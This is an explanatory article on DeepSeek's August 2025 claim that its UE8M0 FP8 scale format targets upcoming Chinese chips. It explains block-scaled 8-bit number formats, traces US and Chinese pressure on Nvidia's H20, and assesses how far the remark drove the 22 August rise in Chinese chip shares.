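# DeepSeek's UE8M0 FP8 remark and the August 2025 rise in Chinese chip shares

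## DeepSeek, Nvidia and Chinese chips before the remark

On 21 August 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its V3.1 language model and said in a pinned comment on the messaging service WeChat that the number format "UE8M0 FP8" was designed for domestic chips that were about to come out. The next day shares in Cambricon, SMIC, Hygon and other Chinese semiconductor companies rose sharply.

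A domestic chip here means an AI accelerator designed by a Chinese company, wherever it is made. Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, described the new model on the day of its release as optimized for Chinese chips. That would have been a change for DeepSeek, which had built the models that made it famous with chips from the American company Nvidia. By August 2025, both the US and Chinese governments were making those chips harder to buy.

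### Training, inference and 8-bit numbers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Training a large model uses thousands of chips in a single computation for weeks, so one unstable chip or slow connection can hold up all the others. Inference is less vulnerable to such faults because it consists of many separate requests, which an operator can route around a broken machine.

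Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, which means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this work, with as many multiply-and-add circuits as will fit and fast memory to keep them supplied with data. The circuits handle only certain number formats. A chip has native support for a format if it can compute in that format directly, without software conversion.

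Most of these formats are floating-point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent (how big the number is) and the rest hold a mantissa (its digits). E4M3, for example, is an 8-bit format with one sign bit, four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. The number 13 is 1.625 × 2³, so the exponent bits record the 3 and the mantissa bits record the .625, as five eighths. Three mantissa bits allow only eight steps from one power of two to the next, so between 8 and 16 the format can hold only whole numbers, and 13.4 is rounded to 13. More exponent bits would widen the range and more mantissa bits would make the steps finer, but in a format of fixed length, adding bits to one means taking them from the other.

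| Format | Total bits | Sign / exponent / mantissa | Largest value | Gap between neighbors from 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 | 1/128 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1/16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 | 1 |
| INT8 | 8 | whole numbers, no exponent | 127 | 1 |

A model of DeepSeek's scale, with 671 billion parameters, takes up about 1.3 terabytes in a 16-bit format and half that in FP8, the family of 8-bit floating-point formats that includes E4M3. FP8 also halves the data that has to move from memory to the circuits and between chips. Multiplication is faster too, because an 8-bit multiplier needs less silicon than a 16-bit one. Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips has twice the peak speed in FP8 that it has in BF16.

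The drawback of FP8 is that it is crude. In E4M3, anything above 448 is out of range, and anything much below 0.002 rounds to zero. Engineers get around this with scale factors. They divide a block of values by a shared scale factor so that the largest just fits, store the results in FP8, and multiply by the scale factor later. UE8M0, which DeepSeek mentioned in its comment, is a format for these scale factors.

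### What DeepSeek ran on

DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which V3.1 was based, entirely on Nvidia hardware. According to the company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The main training stage took less than two months. The full training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

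DeepSeek trained V3 with much of the arithmetic in FP8. Companies had long compressed finished models to 8 bits for inference, but no open-source large model had used FP8 in training before, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hardware that DeepSeek's engineers published in May. Their method relies heavily on scale factors, with a separate one for every run of 128 activations (the intermediate results that pass through the model) and every 128-by-128 block of parameters. In trials on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy compared with BF16 stayed below 0.25%. The model's components still passed their results to one another in BF16.

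DeepSeek had also designed the model around the weaknesses of its chips. The H800 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy US export rules, cutting the bandwidth between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Traffic between servers was about four times slower still. V3 is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, and DeepSeek restricted each token to sub-networks on at most four servers to reduce traffic between them. Zhao and colleagues add that their network design had room for 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over two thousand. Moving this system to another company's chips would have required redoing much of the engineering.

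The same paper contains a wish list for future chips, and two of its items bear directly on the remark of August.

One request concerns accumulation, the adding-up of products. When a Hopper chip multiplies FP8 numbers, its matrix circuits (which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores) align 32 products at a time to the largest exponent among them, keep the top 13 fraction bits and discard the rest. Zhao and colleagues report that this loss of precision affects training stability in large models. They ask for sums in full 32-bit precision, or at least in a precision the programmer can set.

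The other concerns scale factors. Hopper's Tensor Cores cannot apply them, so the chip has to move partial results to its general-purpose circuits, multiply them there and move them back. With a scale factor for every 128 values, this happens constantly and takes up some of the time that FP8 was supposed to save. Zhao and colleagues want chips that take in the scale factors along with the numbers and finish the calculation in one place. They could point to an existing product, Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which natively supports microscaling, a 2023 open standard in which each block of 32 values shares one UE8M0 scale factor.

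Three months before the remark, DeepSeek had published a paper describing the kind of chip it wanted. Its example was an American design, Nvidia's Blackwell, which Nvidia could not sell in China. The paper also mentions Huawei, but for its Unified Bus, a way of connecting chips.

### The H20 between two governments

The H20 was the chip Nvidia could sell in China, on and off. It belongs to the older Hopper generation, and Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the US tightened its export rules in late 2023. The research group Epoch AI describes the Nvidia chips in Chinese hands as mostly H800s and H20s, plus tens of thousands of better ones, probably smuggled in.

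On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later the government added that the rule would stay in place indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity. With no prospect of a license, the rule was in effect a ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer had a use for, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

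Washington reversed its H20 policy in July. In a company post that Fortune (2025) dates to late on 14 July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licenses. The Commerce Department reportedly began issuing them on 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, on the condition that Nvidia give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported this on 10 August in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, citing one unnamed person. Trump confirmed it at a news conference the next day, as Ruwitch (2025) reported in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*. On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief was still calling the 15% an "expectation" for which the government had published no regulation, Fortune (2025) reported.

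By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 (translation from Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*). Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator said it was worried that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and this one did not ban any purchases.

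Officials then began pressing the buyers, and on 12 August three news organizations reported different degrees of pressure. Reuters, in the Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, reported that officials had called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others and asked why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from domestic suppliers, but had not ordered them to stop. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes official notices that discouraged purchases, most strongly for government and national security work. The Information reported that officials had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether. Reuters could not immediately confirm either of the other reports, and its own sources, also unnamed, contradicted the claim of an order. The safest reading is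 that officials applied pressure but did not impose a ban.

That same Tuesday, nine days before DeepSeek's comment, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 5% on expectations of more demand for locally made chips.

### The reported failure on Ascend

The obvious alternative for a Chinese company under pressure to buy domestic chips was Huawei's Ascend line of accelerators. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, which Epoch AI judged too few for training frontier models. In mid-August, the Financial Times published a story suggesting that the chips were also not capable enough for DeepSeek's needs.

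Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* relays a report that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. According to the report, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend but ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's software for programming them. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference.

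There is less evidence for this than the number of articles about it suggests. The account of official encouragement comes from three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The claim that the failure was a main reason R2 missed its planned May launch comes from one person familiar with the project, and an earlier report had blamed a shortage of Nvidia chips as well. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues with Huawei's* is based on the same Financial Times article, so it adds no confirmation.

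Still, the story is plausible. The reported faults are the kind that ruin a long computation shared among many chips, but a service answering separate requests can survive them. There is also good evidence, though from an interested party, that DeepSeek's models did run on Ascend after being trained on another company's chips. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), engineers at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, ran R1 on a system of 384 Ascend chips. Each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens in an answer. They claim better efficiency than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800, but they measure output per unit of a chip's theoretical computing power, which does not show that an Ascend chip is faster or cheaper to run.

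The Ascend 910C has no native support for FP8, as Huawei's xDeepServe team acknowledge in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), so Huawei converts DeepSeek's models to INT8, which stores whole numbers and relies on scale factors to represent differences in size. This works well for inference, where Zuo and colleagues found accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service across 16 benchmarks. But a finished model only has to be converted once, whereas in training the values change at every step and spread over a much wider range, which INT8 handles badly because its values are evenly spaced.

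Most other Chinese accelerators of the time also lacked FP8 support. They supported FP16 or BF16, which use twice as much memory as FP8, and INT8, which required converting the model first.

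## What DeepSeek said and what UE8M0 is

DeepSeek's remark was about chips that nobody could buy yet.

DeepSeek announced V3.1 on its WeChat account on 21 August. The post included the line "DeepSeek-V3.1 uses UE8M0 FP8 Scale for parameter precision," as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. DeepSeek then added a comment under the post: "UE8M0 FP8 is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips."

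DeepSeek gave a different reason in the model card, the page that documents the model on Hugging Face, where the company publishes its models for download. It wrote that it trained V3.1 with UE8M0 scale factors "to ensure compatibility with microscaling data formats." The card now specifies that this applies to both parameters and activations, and refers readers to DeepGEMM, a DeepSeek software library, for details. DeepSeek probably added both points after the release, because they are missing from the copy of the card in *DeepSeek V3.1 GGUF*, a repackaged version of the model.

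DeepSeek did not name a chip or a chipmaker in any of these places. The parameters of V3.1 are in ordinary E4M3, and UE8M0 is the format of their scale factors. UE8M0 could not hold a model's parameters, because it cannot represent negative numbers, zero or anything between one power of two and the next. The announcement said "UE8M0 FP8 Scale", but the comment shortened this to "UE8M0 FP8", which reads like the name of a new kind of FP8.

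V3.1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it can answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek made it by training the original V3 base model on about 840 billion more tokens, so that it could handle longer text, and then fine-tuning it.

### How block scaling works

To convert a block of 32 numbers to MXFP8, the microscaling format with FP8 values, a program does the following:

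1. It finds the largest absolute value in the block.
2. It divides that value by 448, the most E4M3 can hold.
3. It rounds the result to a power of two, which becomes the scale factor.
4. It divides all 32 numbers by the scale factor and rounds each to the nearest E4M3 value, clipping anything still above 448 to 448.
5. It stores the 32 E4M3 values in a byte each, and the scale factor in one more byte.

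To multiply two blocks and add up the products, a chip does not have to undo the scaling value by value. It can work on the small FP8 values and apply both scale factors once at the end:

A · B = X_A × X_B × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₂b₃₂)

Here a and b are the stored values, and X_A and X_B are the scale factors of the two blocks.

The name UE8M0 means unsigned, eight exponent bits, no mantissa bits. A stored byte *e* stands for 2^(*e* − 127), so the format covers every power of two from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷, and the one remaining code marks an invalid result. The format is the exponent field of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) alone.

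If the largest value in a block is 1,000, dividing it by 448 gives 2.23, which is not a power of two, so the program has to choose between 2 and 4. If it rounds up to 4, it stores the scale factor as 129, because 4 is 2² and 2 + 127 = 129. It then divides 1,000 by 4 to get 250. The nearest E4M3 values are 240 and 256, so the program stores 256, which decodes as 256 × 4 = 1,024. If it rounds down to 2 instead, 1,000 becomes 500, which is out of range. The program clips it to 448, which decodes as 896.

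The next table adds a smaller number from the same block, 90, and an FP32 scale factor of the kind DeepSeek used for V3.

| Scale factor | 1,000 becomes | and decodes as | 90 becomes | and decodes as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.232 (FP32) | 448 | 1,000 | 40 | 89.3 |
| 4 (UE8M0, rounded up) | 256 | 1,024 | 22 | 88 |
| 2 (UE8M0, rounded down) | 448 | 896 | 44 | 88 |

The 2.4% error in 1,024 is normal, since rounding to E4M3 can be off by almost 6%. The error in 896 is over 10%, and it affects the largest number in the block, which usually contributes most to the sum.

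The number 90 decodes as 88 with either power of two. Doubling the scale factor changes the stored value's exponent but not its mantissa, so the rounding is the same. A power-of-two scale factor therefore does not make E4M3's steps any coarser, but it can reduce the usable range. An FP32 scale factor maps the largest value in every block to exactly 448, whereas a UE8M0 factor that has been rounded up may map it anywhere between 224 and 448, leaving up to one doubling at the top unused. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, considers this a small loss for E4M3, which covers about 18 doublings from its smallest value to its largest.

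In exchange, the circuit becomes much simpler. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two means adding to its exponent, which causes no rounding error as long as the result stays in range. Combining two UE8M0 scale factors only requires adding two small whole numbers, while combining two FP32 scale factors requires multiplying numbers with 24 significant bits each and rounding the result. A chip designer can therefore build UE8M0 scaling into the matrix circuits with little extra chip area. Blackwell does this. Its multiplication instructions take a scale factor for every 16 or 32 values along with the values themselves, according to *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs*, NVIDIA's guide to programming the chip. DeepSeek's engineers had requested this feature in their hardware paper of May.

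Nvidia's own 4-bit format uses an 8-bit scale factor that, unlike UE8M0, has a mantissa. Colfax Research describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and range, since Nvidia's scale factor is finer than UE8M0 but goes no higher than 448.

### The 75% saving

Geopolitechs also reported that UE8M0 "reduces memory bandwidth overhead by 75%" and called this a game-changer for Chinese chips, which are behind in high-bandwidth memory. The 75% figure is correct only for the scale factor, which shrinks from 32 bits to 8. A chip also has to move the values, which stay the same size.

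| Data moved | Bits with an FP32 scale factor | Bits with a UE8M0 scale factor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale factor alone | 32 | 8 | 75% |
| Block of 32 FP8 values | 288 | 264 | 8% |
| Block of 128 FP8 values | 1,056 | 1,032 | 2% |
| Block of 128 × 128 FP8 values | 131,104 | 131,080 | 0.02% |

The bottom two rows show the block sizes DeepSeek used in V3, first for activations and then for parameters. If every parameter of V3.1 were in a block of the size in the last row, switching the scale factors to UE8M0 would save about 120 megabytes out of roughly 670 gigabytes.

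Most of the memory saving comes from FP8 itself (264 bits for a block of 32 values, against 512 in a 16-bit format). DeepSeek had already made that saving with V3 in 2024. A chip that can compute only in 16-bit formats would not get the full benefit from either model, because it would have to expand the values before using them, and changing the scale factors would not remove that step.

The same article credits UE8M0 with a wider dynamic range and less loss of precision. Both claims are true compared with FP8 values that have no scale factors, but neither is true compared with V3, whose FP32 scale factors have the same eight exponent bits as UE8M0 and a mantissa as well.

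### Designed for domestic chips?

The claim that UE8M0 was designed for Chinese chips is false if taken literally. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues defined the format, under the name E8M0, in the *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* of September 2023. They worked for Microsoft, AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, none of which is Chinese. They published the specification as an open standard through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, and had already tested microscaling formats in both training and inference.

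When DeepSeek posted its comment, the best-known chip with native support for UE8M0 was Nvidia's Blackwell. DeepSeek's own DeepGEMM library, which the model card refers readers to, performs FP8 matrix multiplication on Nvidia chips. According to its documentation, the library supports two generations, Hopper and Blackwell, and requires scale factors to be in FP32 on Hopper and in UE8M0 on Blackwell. DeepSeek added Blackwell support on 20 July 2025, a month before it told its WeChat readers that the format was for domestic chips.

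DeepSeek probably meant that it *chose* the format with the coming chips in mind. "Designed for" is a translation, and the comment was a single line under a product announcement, where a company might well not distinguish between designing a format and choosing it.

The technical record fits this reading well. DeepSeek was running V3 on Hopper chips, which gain nothing from UE8M0, so it could have left the scale factors as they were for its own machines. The change helps only when the model runs on chips with microscaling circuits. Outside China, those were mainly Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell in China, so there they were chips that Chinese companies had yet to release. The comment and the model card can therefore both be true, because V3.1 could run on Blackwell as well as on a domestic chip that follows the international standard.

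If DeepSeek chose the format for those chips, it must have known something about their design before they came out. We can't tell from the comment how fast the chips would be, how many their makers could produce, or whether anyone could train a model on them.

### Compatible with MXFP8, but not identical

V3.1 almost certainly does not use MXFP8 as the standard defines it. DeepSeek's documentation of V3's weights specifies E4M3 values in 128-by-128 blocks, and the V3.1 model card lists the same structure as V3's. The later V4 also uses these blocks, with E4M3 values and UE8M0 scale factors, according to its settings in the *quant_config* of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models.

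A block of that size contains 16,384 values, or 512 microscaling blocks of 32. To convert it, a program only has to copy the one scale factor 512 times, which leaves the stored values unchanged. Rouhani and colleagues had allowed for the reverse in the standard, which lets software remove repeated scale factors when several blocks share one. DeepSeek's layout is in effect MXFP8 with the repeated scale factors removed.

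This works only if the scale factor is a power of two. UE8M0 cannot represent a factor of 2.232, so a program would have to pick a new factor and round all 16,384 values again, adding further error. Nvidia's training software has the same restriction. Zhang explains that on Blackwell the software imitates DeepSeek-style block scaling with MXFP8 circuits by keeping only the exponent of each scale factor, and it stops with an error if the factor is not a power of two. DeepSeek rounded the scale factors during training, so its users do not have to round the values a second time.

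The drawback of larger blocks is that one unusually large number can affect more values, because it sets the scale factor for the whole block and pushes the smallest values toward zero. That number shares its block with 31 others in MXFP8 and with 16,383 others in DeepSeek's parameters.

In a note on V3.1-Terminus, an update to the model, DeepSeek said that the parameters of one component, the output stage of the attention layers, "do not conform to the UE8M0 FP8 scale data format." It promised to correct this in future releases. Software that keeps its scale factors in FP32, as DeepGEMM does on Hopper, would run such a model without trouble. The error suggests that DeepSeek was not yet depending on chips that require UE8M0.

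### What trained V3.1

DeepSeek has not named the hardware behind V3.1's additional training. The model card covers the data and the number format but not the chips.

Most of V3.1's training was certainly done on Nvidia hardware, because the model builds on V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. V3.1 was trained on a further 840 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3. Nvidia chips are also the most likely choice for this additional training, because DeepSeek already had a working FP8 training system for Nvidia's Hopper chips and said the domestic chips it had in mind were not out yet.

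The claim that DeepSeek trained V3.1 "using" UE8M0 is consistent with this, because a Hopper chip can imitate the format by rounding each scale factor up to a power of two and keeping it in FP32. vLLM's *deep_gemm* code does this for inference, using rounded FP32 numbers on Hopper and real UE8M0 bytes on Blackwell. The rounded numbers have the same limits as UE8M0 without saving any circuitry, but they are good enough for preparing a model to run on another chip later.

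### Training with UE8M0 scale factors

Nvidia imitated MXFP8 in the same way to test whether it makes a model worse. In *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with 3,072 Hopper chips. Before each matrix multiplication, they converted the inputs from BF16 to MXFP8 and back, so the numbers had the errors of MXFP8 even though the chips computed in BF16. They compared the model's perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen, with that of a model trained entirely in BF16. The two stayed within 0.5% of each other for the whole run. The models' scores on a general knowledge test and nine reasoning tests also matched.

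The direction of rounding matters. The 2023 standard suggests computing the scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest value and dividing it by 256, the largest power of two in E4M3. For a block with a maximum of 1,000, the scale is 512 / 256 = 2, which clips 1,000 to 896. Mishra and colleagues saw training problems with this rule in a model of 843 million parameters, and the problems disappeared when they rounded up instead. They suspect the clipping caused the problems. The two rules give different results only when a block's maximum lies between 1.75 and 2 times a power of two, but a large model has so many blocks that some will always fall in that range.

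They also found that E4M3 was the better choice for every kind of number they converted, including gradients, the error signals that determine how training adjusts the parameters. Earlier FP8 methods had often used E5M2 for gradients, which has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit. With a scale factor for every 32 values, E5M2's extra range was no longer necessary, and its lower precision did substantial harm in the 8-billion-parameter model.

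This is good evidence that power-of-two scale factors are accurate enough for training, though it comes from a company that sells chips built for them. The experiment did not test blocks as large as V3.1's or a model close to its size. Because the chips only simulated the format, the run could not measure how much time the format saves. Mishra and colleagues say the peak speed of Blackwell's matrix circuits is twice as high in MXFP8 as in BF16.

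By October 2026, researchers outside Nvidia were using the format at a much larger scale. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) ran MXFP8 training on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, using Nvidia B300 chips. They measured the training system's speed, so their work shows that the format is practical at that size, but not that the finished model would be as good.

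The gains are smaller in some kinds of work. Zhang tested MXFP8 on Blackwell in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and then learns from their scores. It shortened each training step by 10.7% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but made a smaller model working on short texts 5% slower. Converting the numbers takes a fixed amount of time per batch, and in the smaller model MXFP8 saved more time than the conversion took only above about 4,500 tokens. Software can also limit the gains, since vLLM turns DeepGEMM off on Blackwell for models known to lose accuracy or speed with it.

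Power-of-two scale factors are also less suitable for formats smaller than FP8. A 4-bit floating-point value covers fewer than four doublings, so losing one is serious. Zhang gives this as one reason Nvidia's own 4-bit format has smaller blocks and scale factors with a mantissa.

Zhang's result on mismatched formats is the most relevant to DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning normally uses one program to write answers and another to learn from them, and both are supposed to run the same model. If one uses power-of-two scale factors and the other uses FP32 ones, they round the same parameter differently and end up with slightly different models. In Zhang's tests, which were short and ran only once per setting, this mismatch doubled the disagreement between the two programs from the first step. Zhang also cites a 688-billion-parameter model whose training collapsed when its developers used MXFP8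 for learning and another FP8 scheme for writing answers. A company that planned to train on Nvidia chips and generate text on Chinese ones would have good reason to want a single format that both could handle exactly.

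## The rise in Chinese chip shares

Investors had little of this technical detail when the Shanghai Stock Exchange opened on Friday 22 August, the morning after DeepSeek's comment. Chip shares opened high and kept rising. Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs AI accelerators, closed up 20% at a record 1,243.2 yuan. 莊 reported for the financial site cnyes that Cambricon's market value grew by 86.6 billion yuan (about $12 billion) that day, to 520.1 billion. Hygon, which designs processors and accelerators, also closed up 20%. SMIC and Hua Hong, which manufacture chips for other companies, rose strongly too.

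| Share | Exchange | Close on 21 August | Close on 22 August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | Shanghai | about 1,036 yuan | 1,243.2 yuan | +20% |
| Hygon | Shanghai | about 155 yuan | about 186 yuan | +20% |
| SMIC | Hong Kong | about HK$51.7 | HK$56.9 | +10.1% |
| Hua Hong | Hong Kong | about HK$47.5 | HK$56.0 | +17.9% |

The Hong Kong closing prices come from Zhitong's *Hong Kong Stock Market Closing (08.22)* (2025). The figures marked "about" are calculated from other closing prices and the reported percentage changes.

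Accounts of SMIC's rise differ, mainly because its shares trade in both Hong Kong and Shanghai. The Hong Kong shares closed up 10%. Geopolitechs reported a 14% rise for the mainland shares, which is consistent with commentary from the brokerage Futu that they closed up more than 10%. Some accounts give 7%, probably from earlier in the session.

The rest of the market rose much less. The CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, gained 2.1%, and a gauge of mainland technology shares gained more than 8%, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the blog post *ICYMI* (2025).

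### The 20% limit

Cambricon, Hygon and SMIC's mainland shares trade on the STAR Market, a section of the Shanghai exchange that opened in 2019 for technology companies. Shares there can rise or fall by at most 20% a day from their previous close, compared with 10% for many other mainland shares.

When a share reaches the limit, investors can still trade it at that price but not above it. Anyone willing to pay more has to wait for the next session. Cambricon and Hygon might therefore have risen by more than 20% without the limit, and their equal gains don't show which share was in greater demand. On Monday 25 August, Cambricon rose another 11.4% and Hygon 12.9%, and some of that may have been demand left over from Friday.

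Cambricon and SMIC both reached the limit on 30 September 2024, when investors expected them to benefit from official guidance against Nvidia's chips, as Fortune (2024) reported. Cambricon reached it again on 30 April 2026, the day after reporting that its quarterly profit had almost tripled, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026).

### Cambricon's results and its warning

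By Monday's close, Cambricon traded at 1,384.93 yuan, or 4,463 times its earnings, according to Caixin Global's *AI Chipmaker Cambricon Inches Closer to Becoming China’s Priciest Stock* (2025). The ratio was so high partly because the company had only just become profitable.

On 26 August, Cambricon published its results for the first half of the year. TechNode (2025) reported that revenue rose 4,347.8% to 2.88 billion yuan and net profit was 1.04 billion yuan. Cambricon had lost 533 million yuan a year earlier. The analyst Stacy Rasgon told Fortune (2025) that the company had gone from "tiny to small". The results cover the six months to 30 June, so DeepSeek's August remark did not affect them.

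The next day the shares rose as high as 1,461 yuan and briefly overtook those of Kweichow Moutai, a liquor maker, as the most expensive on the mainland market. They closed at 1,372.1 yuan, up 3.2%, while the Shanghai Composite Index fell 1.8%. Jiang (2025) uses "valuable" loosely in *AI chipmaker Cambricon briefly overtakes Moutai as China's most valuable stock*, because the record was for the price of one share, and a company's value also depends on how many shares it has.

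Cambricon warned investors in August that its share price was rising much faster than those of similar companies and that its valuation might have diverged from its fundamentals, according to Smith (2025), in *‘The Nvidia of China’ says revenue spiked 14X last quarter*. At the close on 27 August, the company was worth about 574 billion yuan, roughly 275 times what it would earn in a year at the pace of its record first half.

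In late October 2026, Hygon and Cambricon were each worth about as much as in late August 2025, after a large rise and fall in between. *Chart of the Day* (Ge, 2026) reported that on 27 October Hygon closed at 187 yuan and Cambricon had a market value of 574.1 billion yuan. Both shares were more than 40% below their highs of around July, although Cambricon's profit for the first nine months had more than doubled. Cambricon's share price of 913 yuan was much lower than in 2025 mainly because the company had about 50% more shares by then. On 12 November it traded above 1,000 yuan, according to 中金在线's *寒武纪日内涨超13%，股价重回1000元上方！* (2026). SMIC had done better, with its Hong Kong shares closing at HK$70.8 in mid-August 2026, 24% above their price on the day after the remark, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

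### Other news that week

The main rival explanation for the rise of 22 August is a report in The Information, an American technology publication, that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on the H20. The suppliers included Samsung, which provided the chip's memory, and Amkor, which packaged it. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, and said only that it constantly manages its supply chain "to address market conditions". Investors had reason to take the report seriously because officials had been pressing Chinese companies for weeks not to buy the H20. If Nvidia stopped making the chip, its Chinese customers would need another supplier.

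A KrASIA article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr dates the report to 21 August, while Caixin Global dates it to 22 August. The dates can both be right if the report appeared on Thursday in the United States, when it was already Friday in China. In that case, it came out after the Shanghai market closed at 3 p.m. on Thursday. News accounts place DeepSeek's comment on Thursday but give no time, so Friday was probably the first full session in which investors could act on either piece of news.

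The halt was not necessarily good news for Chinese chipmakers. One of several possible reasons KrASIA lists is that Nvidia wanted to free up production for a newer, Blackwell-based chip for China. That chip would have been a stronger competitor than the H20.

Also on 21 August, Baidu announced that its chip unit, Kunlunxin, had won an order from the state-owned operator China Mobile worth at least a billion yuan. The order was evidence of demand for domestic chips, but it went to a competitor of Cambricon and Hygon. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose 5.7% the following Monday.

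Tencent had said on its mid-August earnings call that it had several possible sources of chips for inference. China Securities, a broker quoted by Zhitong, cited this and DeepSeek's new model as reasons for optimism about domestic chips. Tencent's comment was more than a week old by Friday 22 August, so it does not explain why prices jumped that day.

Investors were also waiting for half-year results. Cambricon had already reported first-quarter revenue up 4,230% on the year before, so a strong half was no great surprise. On 15 August Cambricon denied online rumors about large orders, revenue forecasts and new products. Investors had at first disliked Hua Hong's acquisition of another Shanghai chipmaker, Huali Microelectronics, but came to see it as good news, according to iTiger's *DeepSeek-V3.1 Addresses Technological Bottlenecks as Tech Wave Sweeps Markets Again*.

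This happened during a rally already well under way. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on the STAR Market, rose a record 28% in August, according to Bloomberg's *China’s AI Chip Boom Fuels Cambricon, Alibaba Stock Rallies* (2025). Cambricon more than doubled between mid-July and 25 August.

### How much the remark caused

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They take the share's return on the day, subtract the return expected from the whole market's movement, and attribute the rest to the news. Cambricon rose 20% on 22 August and the CSI 300 rose 2.1%, so a crude version of this calculation leaves about 18 percentage points.

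This works only if there was one important piece of news. There were at least two, they probably arrived between the same two closes, and both pushed prices up. The 18 points combine their effects with that of investors buying because the share had been rising. They are also a minimum, because the daily limit capped the rise.

Minute-by-minute share prices could help separate the two causes if investors learned of one during trading hours and the price jumped at that moment. But the high opening on Friday suggests that much of the news was already out by then, so these prices might not separate them.

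Another approach is to compare shares that the two pieces of news should have affected differently. A halt to the H20 would help almost every Chinese chipmaker. DeepSeek's comment, taken literally, should have helped mainly the designers whose chips would support the format. According to Geopolitechs, these included Cambricon and Moore Threads, both of which had chips that supported FP8. But Cambricon's and Hygon's gains both stopped at 20%, and Moore Threads had not yet gone public. Huawei, the company many people thought DeepSeek meant, is not publicly traded. SMIC and Hua Hong stood to gain from higher sales of domestic chips whatever number format those chips used, so their rise fits the H20 report at least as well as the comment.

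Reporters at the time disagreed about the cause. Futu's commentary called DeepSeek the "most direct catalyst", and Zhitong's headline also credited it. Bloomberg credited the report about the H20, as did Investing.com's *China chip stocks rally on Nvidia woes* (2025), which does not mention DeepSeek. KrASIA put the H20 first and described DeepSeek's announcement as a further boost. These accounts are good evidence that investors were talking about both, but reporters explaining a rally on the day it happens can't measure how much each cause contributed.

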